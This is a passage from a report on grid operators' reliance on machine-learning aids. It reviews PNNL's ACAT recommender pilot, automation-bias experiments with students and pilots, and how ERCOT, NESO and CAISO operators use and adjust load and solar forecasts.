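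Certified operators are hard to recruit because they have shifts to cover, so researchers often turn to other people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with relevant knowledge of the subject or of AI. Students can find a confusing label or show that a scenario takes too long, but they are poor substitutes in a reliance test. Their first answers will often be wrong, which leaves few cases in which someone could keep a right answer despite bad advice. They also don't risk losing a certificate or having to answer for a blackout. Engineers know the physics but may not know how operators work on a shift, and even a certified operator tested alone lacks the colleagues who might catch a mistake.

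It makes sense to correct the screens and scenarios with students and engineers first, and save the operators' time for the two-stage test. PNNL offers credit hours towards NERC certification to encourage utilities to take part in its simulator training. Operators need those hours anyway, so running tests during such training would take fewer operators away from their desks.

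## Over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments

In the most detailed experiment with a machine-learning recommender for grid contingencies, the only participant mostly ignored its advice. In experiments on other kinds of control work, mainly with students, many participants followed an aid when it was wrong, even though they could see the correct information. This difference probably has more to do with the tools than with the people. Most of the aids in the student experiments were easy to read and usually right, while the grid recommender was hard to read and often proposed drastic action.

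### PNNL's pilot with the ACAT recommender

To build ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), PNNL's researchers simulated many states of one grid, varying demand and generation. They ran a contingency analysis on each state and trained a neural network on the violations they found. When a new problem arises, an algorithm compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out a series of steps towards one of them. The neural network checks whether those steps would cause further violations, and ACAT then displays the steps as text on a large monitor. The pilot version covered only line and transformer losses on a grid with a fixed layout. PNNL rated it 3 on a nine-point scale of technology readiness, so it was still far from use.

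The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a power-systems research engineer with a doctorate. He had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation, but was not working as an operator at the time. In PNNL's replica control room, he did the jobs of a transmission operator, a balancing authority and a reliability coordinator by himself. One console represented the live grid, and he could test actions on another. He also had a paper operations manual.

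Each trial lasted about ten minutes. The engineer had to find the violation, choose remedial actions and carry them out on the live console. Trials with and without ACAT alternated, and he was free to ignore its advice. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure. Wenskovitch and colleagues mention six scenarios, but the results they describe add up to seven, and *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage*, the fuller account of the pilot, also lists seven.

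The table compares his trials with and without ACAT. The second column is based on the action penalty, a score that rises with the amount of switching and the megawatts of generation moved.

| Scenario | Changes to the grid with ACAT | Heart-based workload with ACAT | Trust in ACAT compared with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | About the same | Too little data | Lower on all five parts |
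| Easy: high voltage in the west | More | Higher | Lower on all five parts |
| Easy: overloaded lines in the west | Fewer | Mixed | Lower on all five parts |
| Medium: overload in the south | Fewer | Lower | Lower on all five parts |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse | More | Higher | Lower for faith and attachment only |
| Medium: voltage collapse in the west | More | Higher on some measures | Lower on all parts except faith |
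| Hard: possible blackout | More | Higher | Lower on all five parts |

His average ratings of ACAT on the five parts of the trust questionnaire ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. In the five scenarios where he rated ACAT below the written procedures on every part, the procedures averaged between 3.00 and 3.33. In the first trial, he considered ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, though he had almost no faith in it. By the second trial, his ratings of its reliability and competence had dropped, and they changed little after that. If an operator's first impression of a recommender is poor, there may therefore be only ten or twenty minutes to correct it.

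The heart sensor indicated slightly more mental load with ACAT. In both conditions, the standard deviation of the time between heartbeats started at 35 to 50 milliseconds and fell between the third and fifth minutes, a sign of rising load. With ACAT, it fell a little earlier. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that the engineer distrusted the recommendations and was thinking hard about their quality. Once he had found a solution, his load was similar with and without ACAT.

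The participant was slightly faster on average without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no significant difference in how many times he tested a solution or how many actions he took per test. With one participant and fewer than 20 trials, only a very large effect would have been significant. The comparison is also less informative because he often disregarded the recommendations, so it mostly compares having ACAT and ignoring it with not having it.

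### Why he set the recommendations aside

ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, but operators know them by substation name. The engineer had to translate each step before he could judge it, and reported that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than carrying out a solution without it. Operators would not have time for this in an emergency.

The recommendations also departed from normal practice. ACAT too often proposed disconnecting customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and too seldom proposed raising generation. It never proposed switching lines or starting idle power plants. Its proposals to disconnect customers left out information an operator would need, such as reactive power (the part of the power flow that affects voltage). According to PNNL's researchers, the engineer resolved every scenario without disconnecting anyone.

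His last reason was that, after one day of training, he had seen too little of ACAT to know how reliable it was. This uncertainty is a reason to check a recommendation carefully, but an operator who has ten minutes and can't read the recommendation may reasonably work on the problem instead.

### Under-reliance or sound judgement

PNNL's researchers describe what happened partly as disuse, their term for rejecting what automation can do. They argue that ACAT objectively helped in two scenarios, the overloaded lines in the west and the overload in the south. In those scenarios, the engineer solved the problem with fewer changes to the grid but still trusted ACAT less than the procedures.

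This evidence is weak. He had already solved the overload in the south without ACAT, so he may have done better the second time because he knew the problem. Practice on the same scenario can't explain the other result, because he worked with ACAT first in that one. But he made more changes with ACAT in four scenarios and fewer in only two. If ACAT had no effect and each of the six results were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time. A lower penalty also does not show that he followed ACAT's advice, since he may have looked at it and then used his own plan.

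He was right to reject ACAT's proposal to disconnect customers when he found a way to avoid it, and this is better evidence that he judged the tool soundly. A simple scoring system might still count the rejection as under-reliance, because disconnecting enough customers does clear an overload. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether a recommendation counts as right if it works electrically but no operator would choose it.

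The engineer's own judgement also failed once. In the scenario with voltage collapse in the west, he had ACAT available and found a plan on the study console that cleared every violation. On the live console, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that a single action would be enough. Some violations remained, which gave a penalty of 78.99. An experienced person can be wrong to trust a shortcut over a tested plan, whether the plan comes from a tool or from their own study.

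To tell whether the engineer was right to set aside ACAT's recommendations, researchers would have to apply each one to the simulated grid by itself and compare the result with what he did. The pilot study reports no such comparison. The engineer seems mostly to have judged a weak tool sensibly, but he might well have set aside a good recommendation too if it was expressed in bus numbers.

### Penalty scores with operations engineers

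A later PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), compared people's performance with that of a recommender working alone. The participants were operations engineering staff, not necessarily certified operators, and they worked on the same 118-bus grid. The study scores both the state of the grid and the actions people take to improve it.

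The system penalty measures how badly voltages and line flows violate their limits. It rises in straight-line segments, and its shape is guided by Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting amount. For example, a rule might give one point for each percentage point of loading between 100% and 110%, and three points for each percentage point above 110%. A line at 118% would then score 10 + 24 = 34 points. If an operator reduced the loading to 105%, the penalty would fall to 5, but the line would still be overloaded.

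The participants reduced the total system penalty in 85% of scenarios. As the example shows, they did not always clear every violation in those scenarios.

The action penalty has a continuous part and a discrete part. In the pilot, the continuous part included how far generators moved from their previous output, and the discrete part counted actions such as switching capacitors or starting generators. Suppose one plan lowers one generator's output by 60 megawatts and raises another's by 60, while a second plan only switches two capacitors. The first plan's 120 megawatts of movement give it the higher continuous score, but the second plan isn't necessarily better, because its two switching actions count toward the discrete part.

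The published comparisons with the recommender use the continuous score:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Person with recommender against person alone | Equal or lower penalty in 57% of scenarios |
| Person with recommender against recommender alone | Lower penalty in 83% of scenarios |

The 57% is weak evidence that the recommender helped. In the other 43% of scenarios, people made larger changes with it than without. The 57% includes ties, so a participant who ignored the recommender and repeated the same plan would count as a success. If the recommender made no difference and there were no ties, people would still make smaller changes with it in about half the scenarios by chance.

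The 83% is more informative about the recommender's weakness. People usually found a less disruptive plan than the recommender did, either by improving its advice or by ignoring it. An operator who accepted every recommendation would have missed those less disruptive plans. This supports the engineer's caution in the pilot, at least if small changes in generation are a fair measure of a good plan.

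The two studies should not count as independent evidence. The pilot apparently took its penalty formulas from an earlier version of the 2023 paper. The studies also share several authors and a test grid, and their recommenders use the same type of algorithm. The percentages could come from small counts, such as 4 out of 7 scenarios and 5 out of 6. If so, a single different result would change either percentage considerably.

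### When an aid stays silent or gives a wrong instruction

The ACAT studies used only the mistakes that the recommender happened to make. No published experiment appears to have given grid operators deliberately wrong recommendations to find out how many they would follow, and TenneT's GridOptions study included no poor solutions. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET's simulators now support tests with people, but the project does not appear to have published results from operators yet. The controlled evidence on over-reliance therefore comes from other tasks.

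*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

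The aid raised the average number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7. The results are less favourable when broken down by what the aid did. The figure of about 6.0 for students without the aid follows from the total, and the other numbers come from the reported averages.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
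| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.2 among students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

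By these figures, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it worked and lost about 0.52 when it failed. It would stop being useful overall if it failed on about one event in five, assuming people behaved the same at any failure rate. If a mistake during a failure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point would fall to about 2.4% of events. A grid tool could improve operators' average performance and still do harm overall if its rare failures came during dangerous overloads.

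Silent failures have also misled operators on a real grid. *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes how the control-room alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:14 that day without the operators knowing. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had disconnected and reconnected, but the operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the discrepancy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines disconnected after touching overgrown trees, and the last of these was the line the neighbouring utility had called about. The outages later spread, and about 50 million people lost power.

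The alarm software did not use machine learning, and its failure was only one of several causes. The case is still relevant because the operators treated the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing was wrong. An operator could make the same mistake with a security classifier that shows no dangerous contingencies because it has stopped updating. Such a tool should display the time of its last successful run, so that operators can tell whether an empty list means it found no dangerous contingencies or has stopped working.

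Control rooms have several people on duty who could catch each other's errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, the 96 who worked in pairs missed as many events that the automated aid did not announce, and followed as many of its wrong instructions, as the 48 who worked alone. The experiment may understate how much a colleague can help, because the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve. But a colleague in a control room also has other work, and may assume that the person at the desk has checked.

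Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and telling students that they must check the aid produced no significant improvement. Explaining the two types of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6 but did not change omission errors. A general reminder on a grid tool's screen is therefore unlikely to protect operators by itself.

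### Checking the data without noticing the error

People who check a recommendation can still miss what is wrong with it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The students had to diagnose faults such as a blocked valve, order a repair and meanwhile keep conditions stable. Fourteen worked without an aid, and three groups of 14 each used a different one. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the student agreed.

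All three aids gave correct diagnoses for 18 faults and then a wrong one. The students had passed a test on diagnosing faults, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory data. Manzey and colleagues concluded that some of those who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in.

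The researchers tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what the readings were or how they related to each other, and three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low.

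A log of opened screens would not show whether an operator had overlooked information on them. Someone using GridOptions could open the table of line loadings, look at the right line and still not notice that it would be overloaded. Asking operators to enter the highest loading before accepting a recommendation might help, because they would have to read the number. The experiments did not test this, and operators might find it a nuisance during an emergency.

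The second experiment also tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the rest got only correct ones until the final fault.

| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Students | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 44 | 9 |
| One earlier failure | 44 | 2 |

Students who had earlier seen the aid fail also checked more of the necessary data on ordinary faults (97.4% compared with 92.0%). Their trust fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking carefully. A TSO that measured only trust could therefore miss a lasting improvement in how operators use a tool.

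In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students were about as likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis after receiving 20 correct ones as after five. The researchers had expected a longer run of correct advice to make people less careful. But all 20 correct diagnoses came within a few hours, so the result is weak evidence about how an operator would behave after using a reliable tool for months.

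When students had to work without an aid again, those who had used the most automated one became slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its target range, while those who had used the other aids improved. They could still diagnose faults as well as before, so they got worse only at the part of the job that the aid had done for them. A grid tool that carried out switching sequences might similarly leave operators able to recognise an overload but slower to clear it by hand.

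### Ignoring help in a chemical plant

Students do not always over-rely on automated advice. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed 92 people at a simulated formaldehyde plant, mostly chemical engineering master's students and a few university staff. One of the four groups had on-screen procedures and an AI tool that suggested how to respond to faults. The other three had only paper or digital procedures.

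Many participants who had the AI tool preferred the digital procedures. Some used the tool only when they realised they would not have time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. A few did not notice its suggestions at first or skipped important steps while following them.

Amazu and colleagues do not say how many participants did each of these things or how often the rejected suggestions were correct, so their observations suggest under-reliance but can't establish how common it was. The reason for the confusion is still useful to grid designers, because an operator is likely to follow the TSO's written procedure when a tool recommends something different and does not explain the difference. ACAT's engineer behaved similarly, although he had far more experience than these participants.

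The plant study shows that people under pressure may not follow human advice either. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but all of them also dealt with other alarms. Those alarms could also have distracted them from a recommendation on a screen.

### Seeing the situation before the advice

Giving people a chance to assess the situation first may help them reject bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* tested this with people recruited online, who had to approve or abort a Mars landing. The AI was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, with 90 participants in each. In the unreliable phase, it failed under particular weather conditions that the participants did not know about.

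Some participants saw only the proposed landing path, while others first saw information about the satellites, the weather and the angle of entry. All participants made an initial decision before seeing the AI's decision, then made a final one.

With the unreliable AI, participants who had seen the background information were less likely to end up agreeing with it when it was wrong, and more likely to when it was right. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell towards 40%, but ideally it would have been zero. The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, concludes that participants could tell when to rely on the AI. That is too strong if they still ended up with its wrong answer about 40% of the time. However, some participants had probably made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer, so not all of this agreement was over-reliance.

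The background information required more effort from participants and changed how often they agreed with the AI's errors, but it did not significantly change how much they trusted the AI. The participants had no time limit, whereas an operator facing a fast-developing overload may not have time to study the situation fully before looking at a recommendation. GridOptions already shows the situation before its recommendations, but it usually does so hours before the congestion.

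### What carries over to grid operators

A TSO cannot use these error rates to predict how often its own operators would follow bad advice, because the rates vary widely even within one type of simulator. In the first life-support experiment, 43% of the students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the students in the second experiment who had not seen the aid fail before. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same kind in which the rate ranged from 21% to 75%.

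Professional experience does not prevent over-reliance. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice led them to do worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice was wrong. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. This makes it plausible that certified grid operators would also follow some bad recommendations.

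Operators have a stronger reason to check than students do, because they are responsible for the result. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This suggests that a TSO should make clear who is responsible for checking a recommendation, especially when several people are on duty, although the correlation does not prove that the feeling caused the errors.

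Grid recommendations are also harder to check. In the life-support experiments, students needed only a few readings to check a diagnosis, and the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong one. Students completed about 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults but 91% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system. To check a switching plan, an operator may have to run a separate study, which will not reveal a forecast error if the
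 plan and the study use the same forecast.

ACAT's developers could correct its most obvious faults, the bus numbers and the frequent proposals to disconnect customers. Operators would then have fewer reasons to ignore its recommendations, but also fewer reminders to check them. A test of the improved version should include wrong recommendations that look as familiar and readable as the right ones, because the test cannot detect over-reliance if operators reject the wrong ones at a glance.

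## How control rooms use machine-learning forecasts

A forecast can influence a whole day's decisions without any operator choosing to accept it, because other software takes it as an input. By contrast, an operator has to look at a recommended action to reject it. Control rooms already use forecasts every day, so the evidence in this section comes from TSOs' own accounts of operators at work rather than from experiments.

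### From the weather to the reserves

Electricity demand depends mainly on the weather, the time of day and the day of the week, while wind and solar output depend on wind speed and cloud cover. A model trained on past weather and past measurements of demand and output uses a weather forecast to predict both in megawatts. Operators care most about net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, because other power plants have to supply it.

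Suppose the forecast for one hour is 60,000 megawatts of demand, 15,000 of wind and 10,000 of solar, so forecast net load is 35,000. Demand then turns out 1,000 higher, wind 1,500 lower and solar 1,200 lower. Net load is 38,700, almost 11% above the forecast, although the demand forecast was off by less than 2%.

In *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*, Mago describes what ERCOT, the TSO for most of Texas, does with its wind and solar forecasts. Before the day begins, ERCOT uses them to check whether enough plants will be available to cover forecast demand plus reserves, the spare capacity held against errors and breakdowns. The same forecasts go into the studies used to decide whether a line can go out for maintenance. During the day, forecasts in five-minute steps help the dispatch software position other plants before wind or solar output changes.

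Some changes on the grid happen too quickly for operators to respond using forecasts. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) lists three occasions in April 2026 when power flows in Texas exceeded a limit that protects a wide area of the grid. Two lasted 40 seconds each, and ERCOT attributed both to rising solar output.

### Why reliance on a forecast is hard to see

Operators have to act to follow a tool's recommendation, but they can rely on a forecast without doing anything. According to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*, ERCOT's software has automatically copied the latest wind and solar forecasts into the operating plans used in its studies since 2017. The record is the same whether an operator examined a forecast and agreed with it or never opened it.

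Distrust can be equally hard to see, because an operator who doubts the wind forecast may leave it unchanged and ask for another plant to start.

The two-stage test, in which operators decide before and after seeing a tool's output, is also hard to apply here, because few people could predict a day's demand unaided. Researchers can instead compare the original forecast, the operator's final figure and the actual demand.

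### ERCOT's choice among forecasts

ERCOT forecasts demand for each of the next 168 hours and updates these forecasts hourly. It also forecasts demand for the next two hours in five-minute steps. Woodfin and Billo (2024), in *Board Education*, explain that the hourly forecasts include four from one in-house model, which uses neural networks, linear regression and data from 49 weather stations. These four differ only in the weather forecast they use.

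| Forecast | Weather behind it |
|---|---|
| E | One weather forecast for all zones |
| E1 | A different weather forecast for all zones |
| E2 | The most extreme forecast for each zone, for the next day |
| E3 | The most extreme forecast for each zone, from the fourth day on |
| M | None of its own: the average of these four and two from the control-room software |

An operator who switches from E to E2 is choosing a forecast that assumes more extreme weather, not a better model. E2 may describe a day that no weather service predicts, because each zone's extreme can come from a different source. M is an average that includes the extreme cases, so it is less neutral than an average sounds.

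Operators at ERCOT select which load forecast to use. ERCOT's manual for the desk that checks plant availability (2021) includes the step "Review and Select Load Forecast". According to ERCOT's *Load Forecasting Overview* (2019), operators had an in-house model selected more than 90% of the time. Five of the seven models were in-house then, so random selection would have produced an in-house model about 71% of the time. Operators clearly preferred the in-house models, but the figure does not show whether they picked the best model on a given day.

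ERCOT publishes every model's forecast and marks the one in use, so anyone could compare the operators' selections with a fixed rule such as "always use M". ERCOT does not appear to have published such a comparison itself. It also publishes a backcast, which reruns the model with the weather that actually occurred. If a forecast was 2,000 megawatts too low and the backcast is 500 too low, the weather forecast accounts for about 1,500 megawatts of the error. In that case, judgement about the weather might help more than a new demand model.

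ERCOT aims for an average error of 4,000 megawatts in its day-ahead net-load forecasts, about 4.4% of the 91,134-megawatt peak it recorded in July (ERCOT, 2026). Woodfin reported in June 2026 that ERCOT was meeting this goal. Errors can be much larger on individual days, so ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates the potential error two days ahead as low, medium or high. For the peak on 1 August 2026, the report rated the potential error low for demand and wind but high for solar. The solar rating was enough to make the net-load rating high too, which meant a possible shortfall of more than 4,000 megawatts.

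Sometimes ERCOT publishes a demand forecast that it expects to be too high. Woodfin and Billo explain that the posted forecasts generally leave out the cuts that some customers make when power is scarce or expensive. ERCOT wants those customers to see the shortage and respond to it. If they do, demand will be lower than forecast.

### NESO's solar nowcasts

A nowcast is a forecast for the next few hours. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit company, developed one for NESO that combines satellite images of cloud with weather forecasts and live solar data. A first operational version reached the control room in December 2022, according to NESO's *Innovation in Action*. It updates every 15 minutes. NESO's traditional weather forecasts updated roughly every six hours, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

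In NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the forecasting tool's measured improvement depends heavily on which earlier forecast it is compared with. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, an early version had an average error of 233 megawatts, against 650 for NESO's own 2021 model. This comparison is the source of the claim in Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that the tool is 2.8 times more accurate than its predecessors. Compared with the two forecasts in use later in the project, the tool's errors were 38% and 39% lower, which makes it about 1.6 times as accurate.

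The reduction in large errors probably matters more to operators. One of the older forecasts was wrong by a gigawatt on 23% of days (about 84 a year), compared with 5% (about 18 a year) for the new one.

NESO displayed the nowcast on a large control-room screen for more than two years, and its control room engineers consulted it daily. This is good evidence that they found it worth looking at, but weaker evidence that they relied on it, because someone can read one forecast and plan by another. The project had meant to explore ways of measuring how users interacted with the tool, and user satisfaction was one of its success criteria, but the close-down report gives no figures for either.

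NESO estimates that the tool saves over £40 million a year. It calculated this from the improvement in the forecast, using a rule of thumb that reducing the daily demand forecast by 10 megawatts saves about £20 million a year. The calculation doesn't include anything operators did, so it doesn't show how they used the tool.

### California's manual adjustments

The California ISO (CAISO), the TSO for most of California, has the best public record of operators changing forecasts. Its operators can raise or lower the demand forecast that the market software uses, and the software then schedules plants and imports to meet the adjusted forecast. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by CAISO's market monitoring department, gives the average changes.

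| Adjustment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Day ahead, average over all hours | 656 MW | 370 MW |
| Hour-ahead and 15-minute markets, largest morning average | about 70 MW | about 770 MW |
| Hour-ahead and 15-minute markets, largest evening average | about 1,800 MW | about 1,400 MW |
| 5-minute market, largest evening average | similar to 2025 | about 430 MW |

The adjustment for a single hour can be far above these averages. CAISO's *Day-Ahead System Summary* (2025) for 23 September lists no adjustment for the first six hours, but 3,853 megawatts for the eighth, which is 14% of that hour's forecast of 27,346 megawatts.

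CAISO says it makes real-time adjustments to correct for inaccuracies in the models and to have spare capacity that can raise output quickly. Some of the largest adjustments, on 14 and 15 March 2025, coincided with unusually low solar output and plants that departed from their schedules. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May.

*Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2024) gives another reason operators raise the demand forecast. When supply is tight, a higher figure stops the market from giving low-priority exports capacity that California may need. An operator who fully trusts the forecast may therefore still raise it.

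The practice costs money because companies that supply customers buy the extra power at the 15-minute price and sell it back at the 5-minute price, which is usually lower in the evening. If the prices were $60 and $50 per megawatt-hour, an unneeded 1,000 megawatts for one hour would cost them $10,000. The adjustments also help widen the gap between the prices.

In 2025, the difference between CAISO's day-ahead and 15-minute forecasts of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) ranged from −7,600 to 6,500 megawatts. CAISO's forecasts are not especially poor, though. Its *Forecasting Forum* (2026) puts the average day-ahead demand error near 2.3% since 1 May 2026 across the areas in its day-ahead market.

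### How to score an adjustment

Forecasts are usually scored by their mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. In this invented example, an operator raises four forecasts (all figures are in megawatts).

| Forecast | Adjusted | Actual | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,040 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,210 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,180 | 80 | 30 |
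| 900 | 1,000 | 910 | 10 | 90 |
| **Average** | | | **35** | **55** |

Two of the four adjustments reduced the error, but the average error rose from 35 to 55. All four were in the right direction, because they raised forecasts that were too low. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the original error. Adding 50 to a forecast that is 40 too low cuts the error to 10, but adding 100 to one that is 10 too low increases it to 90.

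The mean absolute error treats a surplus and a shortage as equally bad, which operators do not. Before the adjustments, the forecasts were too low by a total of 140. Afterwards, they were too low by 30 and too high by 190. If each megawatt of shortage costs *k* times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the operator did some good whenever

140*k* > 30*k* + 190

which is true if *k* is above about 1.7. A TSO that considers a shortage ten times as costly should be glad of these adjustments, even though they made the forecasts less accurate.

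The control room should still ask whether it needed an operator to make the adjustments, which averaged 75 megawatts. The operator was right to add a margin but put most of it in the hours that needed it least. Adding a flat 75 megawatts to every forecast would have given an average error of 42.5, a total shortage of 5 and a total surplus of 165, all better than the operator's results.

### New information or extra caution

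An operator's adjustment to a forecast may reflect information that the model lacks, or it may add only caution, which a fixed rule could supply. The two cases look alike in a log, but comparing the adjustments with a flat margin helps to separate them.

Operators can correct a forecast when they have information the model lacks. Astronomers know the timing of a solar eclipse to the second, but a model may have been trained only on ordinary days, with no examples of solar output collapsing under a clear sky. If neither the model nor its weather data includes the eclipse, an operator can subtract the expected loss of output while it lasts. Similarly, a model may predict 300 megawatts from a wind farm because the wind is strong, when the operator has just heard by telephone that the farm is disconnected. In 2015, ERCOT introduced manual changes to its wind forecast for weather that the forecasting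 process had failed to capture.

It is less clear whether operators should correct for holidays, because ERCOT's demand models already include them. An operator who lowers the forecast for a holiday may be subtracting the same effect twice. Operators therefore need to know a model's inputs before they correct it, and those inputs change. For example, CAISO has been automating the correction for programmes in which customers agree to use less power at set times. Previously, a neighbouring TSO emailed CAISO's forecasters, who always included a reduction of at least 5% of demand but evaluated smaller ones before deciding whether to include them. In the new process, the TSO submits a schedule and the software includes it by default. An operator who kept subtracting the reduction by hand would count it twice and make the forecast worse.

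CAISO's forecasters have also found that models trained on data from 2022 onwards can underestimate demand when large new consumers have since connected, because the training data includes years without them. An operator who knows that a new 200-megawatt site is running has a good reason to raise the forecast until the model is next retrained.

A useful record of an adjustment would name the cause, the hours affected and the expected megawatts. An entry such as "Wind farm disconnected, 14:00 to 18:00, minus 300" can be checked against what happened, unlike "uncertain conditions." Much of CAISO's evening adjustment looks like caution rather than a response to a specific cause. If operators were mainly correcting a demand forecast that was too low, they should need similar corrections in the 15-minute and 5-minute markets, yet they add about 1,000 megawatts more in the 15-minute market. Newer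 forecasts in the 5-minute market may explain some of the difference, but most of it seems to be a margin against surprises.

### Whether operators abandon a forecast after it errs

One psychological explanation for why people override forecasts is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. The participants were not grid operators, and no published experiment appears to have repeated the test with grid operators.

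The closest control-room example is from California in 2023. In late May, CAISO began making much smaller evening adjustments in its hour-ahead market. On 20 July, they averaged 710 megawatts. That evening, the market scheduled more than 8,000 megawatts of exports for one hour, and then supply and demand changed quickly. CAISO had enough capacity for its own customers but barely enough for the exports as well, and it declared a level 1 energy emergency alert. The adjustments were much larger by the next day and stayed larger for the rest of the year.

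After one bad evening, operators ended about eight weeks of smaller adjustments and increased the margin they added to the forecast. They kept using the forecast, so although the change looks like algorithm aversion, they had not replaced an algorithm with their own judgement. Their strong reaction to one near miss may have been reasonable, because a shortage is so much worse than a surplus, and Hildebrandt thinks a larger adjustment would probably have reduced the exports and left more room. Meanwhile, CAISO was trying out statistical methods in the day-ahead process to depend less on operators' judgement.

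If operators override forecasts because they have lost faith in them, they should do so more after any large error. If they are being cautious, they should add megawatts after a forecast that was too low but not after one that was too high. ERCOT and CAISO have the data to check which is true. Until someone does, caution fits California's record better, because the average adjustments are so consistently upward. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who saw a life-support aid fail also kept using it, but checked it more carefully.

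### Turning a range into one number

Both the ERCOT procedure and the California market software need a single demand figure for each interval, but a probabilistic forecast gives a range. NESO's operators see a most likely value for solar output along with the 10th and 90th percentiles, according to pv magazine. Suppose the most likely value is 4,000 megawatts and the percentiles are 2,500 and 5,000. An operator who has to enter one number will probably enter 4,000, and the range then has no effect on the plan, even if the forecast is well calibrated.

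The range becomes useful when a procedure converts it into reserves. The operator could keep 4,000 megawatts as the forecast and hold 1,500 megawatts of other capacity in case output falls to 2,500. NESO tested this idea on past data, without control-room operators, by feeding the solar ranges into a program that sets reserves. It found that reserves could have been up to 96 megawatts lower in each half-hour.

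Since mid-2023, CAISO has used a regression in live operation to estimate the percentiles of the error in its day-ahead net load forecast. Each day, staff choose one percentile as the margin. The procedure calls for the 50th percentile when uncertainty is moderate, the 75th or 97.5th when it is high, and the 25th or no margin when it is low. The market monitors had no record of the daily choices for 2025, so they inferred them from the size of the adjustments.

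| Percentile chosen, 2025 | Days | Average margin | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 15 | 2,732 MW | 98% |
| 75th | 41 | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 50th, most of the day | 71 | 1,052 MW | 79% |
| 50th, peak hours only | 48 | 1,538 MW | 81% |

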